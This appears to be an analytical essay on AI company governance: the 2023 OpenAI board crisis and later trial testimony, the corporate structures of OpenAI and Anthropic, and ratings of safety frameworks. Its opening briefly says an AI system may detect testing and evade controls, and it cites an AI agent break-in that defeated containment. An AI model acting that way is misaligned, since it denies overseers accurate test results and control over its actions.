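The value of those tests depends on whether a model behaves the same way outside them. An O-ring could not detect that it was being tested, but an AI system might, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, and it might also work around the controls that people put on it. Studying O-rings, valves or foam does not prepare an organisation for a part that does this. The nearest parallel is the dishonesty at Boeing, but there investigators could question the people who misled the regulator.

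Kroll and colleagues reject this framing. They think that treating AI as a wholly new kind of danger leads people to ignore what safety researchers already know, and that surprising behaviour in a complicated system isn't a sign of radically new abilities. They are right that much of the existing knowledge applies to any machine. A company that ignores its testers, for example, is unsafe whatever technology it uses. But since the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, developers can no longer treat a system defeating its own containment as a distant possibility, which makes the old lessons more urgent but also insufficient.

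Barkett and colleagues have proposed, but not carried out, a test of whether AI companies are learning or normalising risk. Most frontier developers publish safety frameworks of the kind that California requires, and sometimes revise them. The revisions should follow new evidence about safety if a company is learning, and loosen its rules after competitors' launches if it is normalising risk.

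## What did the OpenAI board crisis of 2023 show?

OpenAI's directors had formal power over their company, unlike Roger Boisjoly, who could argue against launching *Challenger* but could not stop the launch. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted what he told them. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

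### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit company to raise money from investors, whose profits it capped. Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). It also supplied much of OpenAI's computing power.

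The nonprofit's board controlled everything, including the for-profit company. Unlike ordinary shareholders, Microsoft and the other investors had no say in who sat on it. Most of its members were independent and held no shares in OpenAI, which left them free to put the mission before profit. (OpenAI completed a restructuring of its for-profit business in October 2025.)

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman sat on it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Four votes were therefore just enough,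 whereas a year earlier, when the board had nine members, removing a director would have taken five.

### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day, shortly before they told the public. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that Brockman resigned within hours.

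Microsoft had very little notice of Altman's firing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sided with Altman, who spent the weekend negotiating his return. The remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a proposal, never carried out, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever later confirmed these talks in court, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

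On Sunday the directors stood by their decision in a statement that Murati apparently refused to sign. They then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask how things were going. "Directionally very bad," she replied. Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) describes 78 messages between the two over 14 hours. In one, Murati told Altman she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision.

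Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and Nadella offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 employees, over 95% of the company, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Murati was the first signatory. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo kept his seat and was joined by the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, who became chairman. In messages to staff, OpenAI's leaders promised an independent review and said Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told employees that the company had lost none of them.

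### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors led to his dismissal. It said that worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was moving, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors and customers had not driven the decision. It found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had also acted hurriedly, without giving advance notice to key people outside the board, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems among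 the company's managers and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI.

The new board responded by expressing full confidence in Altman and giving him back his seat. But WilmerHale had also concluded that the old board's announcement accurately described its reasons for firing Altman, mainly that he had not been candid. It is unclear whether the lawyers thought he had misled the directors, because OpenAI did not publish the full report. Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

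Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had an interest in finding that the deal had been sensible. This doesn't prove that they influenced the lawyers, but the findings would be easier to rely on if outsiders could read them in full.

Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the summary implies. Part-time directors can't inspect a model themselves. If they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about its testing, they don't know whether it is safe, even if no particular product has alarmed them.

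### Toner and McCauley's account

Toner gave some examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. According to Toner, he gave them inaccurate information on several occasions about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had.

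Toner also accused Altman of lying to other directors to try to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a research paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. The directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him. In October 2023 two executives said that they couldn't trust Altman either, and sent the directors supporting screenshots. Toner acknowledged that Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, but said that after years of such incidents the four directors had stopped believing him.

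In *The Economist* that same week, Toner and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had privately told the board they believed Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They also complained that employees, the press and the public had not seen WilmerHale's report.

Taylor replied by citing WilmerHale's conclusions and the staff's support for Altman, but didn't address Toner's examples. He and Summers later answered the one about ChatGPT, pointing out that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also said Altman had been highly forthcoming with them. Their explanation of the release makes the silence about ChatGPT look less suspicious, but it has no bearing on the startup fund or on what Altman told the directors about safety.

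### Testimony under oath

Much more evidence came out in 2026 through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a business, but his lawyers made Altman's honesty central to the trial that spring in Oakland, California.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that the independent directors, or D'Angelo alone, asked him to collect screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026) reports that Sutskever said he later signed the staff letter to save the company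 from destruction.

Murati had supplied much of the material in the memo. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. When a lawyer asked whether, by autumn 2023, she had thought he was honest, she paused for a long time and said "Not always," as The Standard reported. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive. She also pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

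Toner repeated under oath that the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" and not on any one event. According to The Verge (2026), she said she had not been surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter because she was used to the board knowing little about what was going on. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication over ChatGPT. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

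According to McCauley, OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she had come to doubt what Altman was telling it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reports her testimony that, after Altman's dismissal, directors heard that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

### The disputed safety review

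The most specific allegation about safety concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the review, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (2026).

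Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that this was true. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was answering a hypothetical question, his testimony isn't evidence that Altman skipped a review. Murati testified that the review went ahead, which contradicts part of Molo's claim if she was talking about the same model.

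Murati's own accusation is narrower but still serious. She says the model was reviewed only because she didn't take the chief executive's word for it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. So the directors were worried partly about safety procedures, even though WilmerHale found that concern about the products' safety had not driven their decision. Murati described her own criticisms as "completely management related".

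### Altman's defence and the verdict

Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said there had been misunderstandings, that he hadn't known about some of the specific accusations, and that the board had handled his removal badly. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Taylor said that Altman had been open about his conflicts of interest. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the attacks on Altman "character assassination".

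Most of these witnesses had something to gain or lose. Achiam and Taylor held positions at OpenAI, and Murati and Sutskever had both founded AI companies. But Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he would have lost money by damaging it, and he wrote his memo long before the lawsuit. Murati had given Altman written criticism as early as September 2022. It is therefore hard to believe that Sutskever and Murati invented their complaints to help Musk. But Murati's 2022 memo was mainly about panic and constantly changing priorities, and it supports the charge that Altman managed people badly much better than it supports the charge that he lied.

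The court did not decide whether Musk or OpenAI was right. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. Even a verdict on the substance might not have settled whether four directors were right to dismiss Altman in 2023, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

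### Did the directors do their job?

One reading of the crisis is that the board used its power properly and stronger forces then defeated it. Choosing the chief executive is one of a board's main duties, and a board can do little else if it can't trust what the chief executive says. The directors' stated reason for firing Altman seemed thin in 2023, but it is more credible now that two of his most senior colleagues have said under oath that he was not always truthful. This reading also explains why the directors acted even though no particular model had frightened them.

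WilmerHale found that the directors were entitled to dismiss Altman but did not have to. They could have tried something milder, such as an outside investigation while he stayed in his job. Toner said that the board had already spent some time trying to set up better procedures, and that two executives saw no point in giving Altman more feedback. But Murati, who knew as much about his faults as almost anyone, thought he should stay.

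The crisis also raised the question of whether these four people should have had the power at all. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas objected that a company, and to some extent everyone else, was at the mercy of four directors who had barely explained themselves. This criticism is fair even if the directors were right about Altman. His return didn't solve the problem, because the public can't remove him either.

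### Haste and silence

Others mostly blame the way the directors handled the dismissal. *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI less so for humanity*, a commentary from the Swiss business school IMD, describes "desperate amateurishness" in a dismissal and rehiring with two interim chief executives in between. The directors had talked intensively for weeks, but their decision surprised the staff. Employees who had never heard the accusations had little reason to side with the board against a successful leader, and rumours spread in the absence of evidence.

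The directors' clearest mistake was making Murati interim chief executive without ensuring that she would defend the dismissal. Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and had not told her team that her own complaints had helped cause it. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". That may be unfair to someone who had not asked for the dismissal, but it also shows how much the directors had assumed about her.

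The directors had reasons for their secrecy. They expected Altman to do all he could to stop them if he found out, and they needed all four of their votes. They also could not easily publish complaints that executives had made in confidence, since some of those executives, according to Toner, feared retaliation. But these reasons apply mostly to the days before the vote. Once Altman had gone, the directors could have given staff and Microsoft a fuller explanation without naming their sources. Deciding in secret also put the four at some risk of groupthink, and an outsider might have asked what they would do if the staff revolted.

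### Power that could leave

A better explanation might not have been enough, because the most valuable parts of OpenAI could leave the board's control. The researchers could take their knowledge to Microsoft, which had the money and the computers and had offered everyone a job. If the directors had held out, Altman might have built much the same technology there, with many of the same people and no nonprofit board above him. The directors had the legal right to let that happen, but doing so could have defeated the purpose of nonprofit control.

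This explains the speed of the collapse better than bad communication does. Murati told Altman on the Sunday night that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", but by Tuesday they had agreed to take him back. Employees had several reasons to want him back. Some stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Toner accepts that others loved their work and their colleagues. She believes that some also feared retaliation from Altman if he returned without their support. Signing the letter became safer as more people signed it, because 750 people who left together could carry on with much the same work.

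The board's legal authority did have some effect. Altman lost his seat on the board for more than three months, D'Angelo kept his, and OpenAI had to submit to a review that it might otherwise have avoided. Nobody knows how many employees would have carried out their threat to leave for Microsoft. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and Microsoft would have needed time to build a working laboratory. If Murati had stood by the dismissal and told her colleagues why she distrusted Altman, fewer of them might have signed.

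Although the directors' mistakes probably made their position worse, it was already weak. They could remove Altman by themselves, but to keep him out they needed the cooperation of senior managers, hundreds of employees and Microsoft. A board that has to win over all of these people within a weekend is a much weaker safeguard than OpenAI's legal documents suggested. The financial pressure on such a board has also grown, because investors and employees would have far more to lose if directors tried this again. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, about ten times its value in the 2023 share sale.

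## Can company structures and safety policies restrain AI leaders?

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had the legal power to do so, but they needed the support of staff and Microsoft for the dismissal to last. OpenAI has since changed its structure. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, designed a different one, and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. These structures determine who can overrule a chief executive. Both companies have also published safety frameworks, which are supposed to establish when someone should do so, before the company is under pressure to launch.

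### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it, but a special class of shares gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation's board can also remove them.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in return for 20 concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to weigh both. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, regards the mission-only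 requirement as the most important concession.

The foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett thinks the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

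*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated alternative ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A launch therefore goes ahead on the chief executive's judgement unless the committee steps in. The agreement with California also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but doesn't specify whether every release counts as such an action.

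The committee can step in only if it knows that something is wrong. Kolter is entitled to the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and to any other safety information that reaches them. If managers kept a bad test result from the directors, he would not receive it under this rule. He could ask for more, since the committee's job includes reviewing how the company develops and releases models, but he would need to know what to ask for. The directors who dismissed Altman had also complained that information was kept from them.

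Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the deal protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that for people in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) therefore includes a condition that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, must not be on the company's board. In September 2026, about a month before that deadline, the foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Two directors could raise an alarm, but the foundation's other directors could outvote them.

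The agreement has some legal force. A San Francisco court can hear disputes about it, and neither side can end it alone. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or gives up its right to appoint directors. It must also give notice before materially changing the safety committee's authority. Notice gives the state time to object, but the agreement doesn't require the state's consent to these changes.

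### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes two bodies with special voting rights.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They elect and can remove four of its seven directors. The board appoints the chief executive, so trustees who lost confidence in Dario Amodei could, in principle, replace him by replacing directors. The trust's power has no expiry date.

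The second is a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei. It holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, including the choice of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders together therefore own about 10% of Anthropic. If each gave away 80% of their holdings, as they have pledged to do, they would own about 2% of the company and still hold a majority of the general vote.

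The founders can use their voting majority only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the votes from their special share are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. These rules prevent any one founder from controlling the company, unlike at companies where one person holds most of the votes.

It is less clear who would win a dispute between the founders and the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them. Anthropic is issuing employees a separate class of shares that carries votes only on certain matters. Its employees would therefore have a formal vote as well as the threat of leaving, which OpenAI's employees had to use to defeat their board in 2023.

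Even before the public offering, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. Lawyers who helped to design the trust explained this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They called it a failsafe and said that the majority required would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Trustees who know that stockholders can overrule them may be more selective about which decisions they oppose.

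Much also depends on who the trustees are. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees now choose their successors, who serve one-year terms. Four seats are filled. Neil Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Trustees can hire experts, but they would have to recognise when they needed one.

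The trust also has no direct equivalent of the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board could still order a delay, as any board can. But trustees who opposed a launch might have to replace directors, and the new directors would then have to overrule management. By then, millions of people could be using the model. The trust is better suited to dealing with a gradual loss of confidence in Anthropic's leaders than with a dispute over an imminent launch.

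### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no trust or foundation that chooses their directors. Google belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and board chair, and he holds a majority of its votes. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026.

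Directors of these companies can order a delay too, and courts would rarely second-guess them. In practice, though, a Meta director who wanted to stop a launch Zuckerberg supported would be opposing the person who can vote the director out. Google's founders no longer run the company day to day, so its chief executive at least answers to someone else.

Founder control can help safety, since a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore investors who complain about a delayed release. Google and Meta also earn enough from advertising to withstand releasing a model late. But nobody inside the company can force such a founder to delay a release. When xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025, its checks on individual employees did not prevent the change, because the company itself had made it.

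### Why a mission may not last

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid polluting a river. A bidder offers its shareholders a higher price for their shares, planning to pollute and keep the extra profit. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the result, so even those who care about the river may take the money. The directors expect this, so they start polluting first to keep control. Hart and Zingales's remedies mostly take power away from shareholders, for example by giving it to a founder or a charitable foundation.

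OpenAI and Anthropic adopted remedies of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. AI companies also depend on scarce researchers and on suppliers of computing power, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", and have given both groups shares or other claims on future profits. These groups gain from profitable risks, as investors do, but unlike most investors they can also cripple the company by withdrawing.

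OpenAI's 2023 crisis is the chapter's main example. The company's value had nearly tripled in about a year, so employees had a lot to lose, and outside investors were considering writing their shares down to zero. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its server access. The chapter says its account of the crisis is partly speculation, and some employees had other reasons to want Altman back. But its explanation requires only that enough people whom the company couldn't replace stood to lose from the board's decision.

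The chapter also discusses who could hold the trustees of Anthropic's trust to account. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties, but Anthropic's trust exists to serve a purpose and has no such beneficiaries. According to the company's legal advisers, Anthropic itself and some groups of long-standing stockholders can sue. They might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow the release of a profitable but dangerous model.

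A company could tie employees' pay to safety by giving them more shares after three years if it has met its safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and directors who had drifted from the mission could set easy targets. Three years may also be too short for the worst dangers to appear. A company could also sell bonds that it need not repay if it keeps its social commitments, or debt that turns into shares if it abandons them. It could then pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. According to the chapter, too few investors are likely to lend on such terms to cover the cost of frontier AI.

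The chapter's argument is now partly out of date. It assumed that AI companies pay in shares because they have little cash, but Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, so it could now afford to pay staff more in cash. But it has also committed about $800 billion to buying computing power, so its suppliers remain very important. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without votes, but they can still influence the company as suppliers.

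The effect of the public offering is harder to predict. A hostile bidder can't take Anthropic over while the founders hold their majority, so Hart and Zingales's mechanism doesn't apply directly. According to the filing, public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. But Anthropic now has a share price, and employees who own shares can see within hours what a delayed model costs them. Those who sell some of their shares, though, will have less of their wealth tied to the company.

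In 2023, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies. He observed that the law doesn't usually rely on ordinary controls for catastrophic dangers such as nuclear weapons and biological hazards, and thought AI safety deserved similarly exceptional treatment. In his view, good corporate governance can help during a transition, but governments should quickly accept that they have a role. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman, similarly wrote in a passage quoted by TIME that private companies alone must not control the roll-out of AI.

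### Guardians who do too much

Tallarita worries that the people who guard a company's mission will give way to its need for money. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept this but add the opposite danger, that guardians may act too boldly and harm both investors and the mission. They know of only three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where self-appointed guardians could override investors whose interests are sharply opposed to the mission.

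When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a board of independent directors, who would choose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their differences privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

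Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors endangered the company and lost their seats, and Altman ended up in charge. Several safety-minded researchers later left, some to found competitors. Anthropic has avoided such a crisis, and Fried and Reiter suggest that the investors' power to remove its guardians may be one reason. That power limits the damage from a rash decision, but it also weakens the guardians when they are right.

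Two failures are very little evidence, and they aren't much alike. The Ben & Jerry's directors took a political stand on a distant conflict, while OpenAI's directors were dealing with a chief executive they didn't trust. Fried also discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the two disputes. Still, legal power alone can't solve the problem described in the argument. Guardians can't know in advance how employees, investors and customers will react, and a failed intervention may leave the mission with fewer defenders than before.

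Fried and Reiter also argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, even wise ones, competitors will take any profitable opportunities those companies refuse. A company that stops building dangerous systems while its rivals continue faces the same problem.

### The case for unusual structures

The best evidence in favour of such structures comes from companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe than in America. The Harvard chapter reports that the limited research finds these companies fairly profitable, and that scholars think foundation ownership can protect a mission and reduce pressure for quick profits. The companies seem to do better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers and see themselves as something like owners.

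OpenAI's overlapping boards are poorly separated. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but people with one-year terms are unlikely to come to feel like owners, according to the Harvard chapter. The comparison with companies such as Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, is also flawed because, as Fried and Reiter point out, those companies' missions fit well with investors' interests. A foundation that wants its company to sell more medicine over the long term has a much easier task than one that may have to stop its company's best product.

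A structure can be useful even if it can't stop a determined chief executive, because many decisions will fall to leaders who are unsure whether to wait. OpenAI's mission-only rule would give a hesitant director a good answer to a colleague who argued that shareholders need the revenue. A committee with explicit power to halt a release can also ask for another week of tests, which is far easier than dismissing a popular leader. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had full control but few established ways to use it short of a crisis. The new arrangements improve on this, though nobody outside the company knows how they would work in a serious dispute.

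A good argument can also be made for Anthropic's structure. The founders' majority protects the company from investors who want faster launches, and the trust can act if the founders go wrong. The lawyers who helped design the trust called it a "modest experiment", which is about right. The structure is probably better at shielding Anthropic's leaders from outside pressure than at protecting outsiders from what those leaders do.

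### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework could help by committing leaders before they are tempted. In its first framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would pause the training of more powerful models or delay their release whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its new framework separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. Anthropic held the same position when it filed to go public. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but will slow down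 only if the rest of the industry does.

The argument has some force. In the invented example earlier, a company that held back when a rival was 80% likely to replace it prevented only about 12 of 61 catastrophes. But holding back still reduced the risk, so to justify going ahead, a company needs to believe that rivals would almost certainly replace it, or that its own presence among the leading companies makes everyone safer. Anthropic believes something like the second, since it uses its position to study powerful models and influence policy. But any company in a race can tell itself this, and outsiders can't easily check whether it is true.

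The change is also relevant to Barkett and colleagues' proposed test of whether companies revise their frameworks because of new evidence or because of competitors. Anthropic mainly cited competitors, and did not claim that its models had proved less dangerous than it had feared. One revision can't establish a pattern, and Anthropic announced this one openly, which is better than leaving a promise in place and breaking it during a launch. But a promise to stop is most valuable when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic's promise did not last long enough for anyone to find out whether the company would have kept it.

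On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It mainly accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI systems while racing to build them first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the signatories are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

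Anthropic's filing gives the central charge some support. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company can sincerely fear a technology and still think it should build it first. But neither the trust nor Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation stopped its leaders from withdrawing the promise that would have limited them most.

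### What the frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic's framework had been among the stronger ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025, before Anthropic's change, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on every criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and supported each score with quotations and suggested improvements.

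Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The table shows the median company's score and the score a company would get by copying the best practice found among the twelve companies.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
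| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Scores for risk governance ranged from 7% to 49%. The gap between the median and the best combined practice is widest in this area. This is rather encouraging because developers can copy reporting lines from banks, though they may need new science to measure whether a model is deceptive.

In an assessment of twelve AI companies, the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and risk committees were almost absent. Many safety frameworks left it unclear who could make or veto the final decision, and used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like a pause. Several measured risk by comparison with competitors, so if one company lowered its standards,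 others could follow without breaking their own rules.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. A company may have good reasons to change a rule that turned out to be useless, but companies don't consistently publish what they changed and why, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a change was sensible.

The percentages depend heavily on the criteria used. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, took theirs from an earlier proposal that one of them co-wrote. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The comparison between companies is more informative than the absolute numbers, because a framework that scores 34% isn't necessarily a third as safe as it should be.

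The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. Outside experts grade companies on dozens of indicators in six areas, including how they treat whistleblowers and what they tell the public. In the December 2025 edition, the highest overall grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral judge. But the index's main finding, that the companies differ a good deal and even the best fall well short of what the graders want, agrees with that of Stelling and colleagues.

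### Documents and practice

Both exercises rely largely on what companies disclose. A developer with an excellent audit team that its framework never mentions would score too low, and one that promises a thorough review but skips it when a launch is late would score too high. Stelling and colleagues warn about this, and note that they generally assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Scores for written procedures would also miss cases like one at OpenAI in 2023, when, according to Mira Murati's testimony, a model went through the company's safety review only because she checked Altman's claim that it didn't need one.

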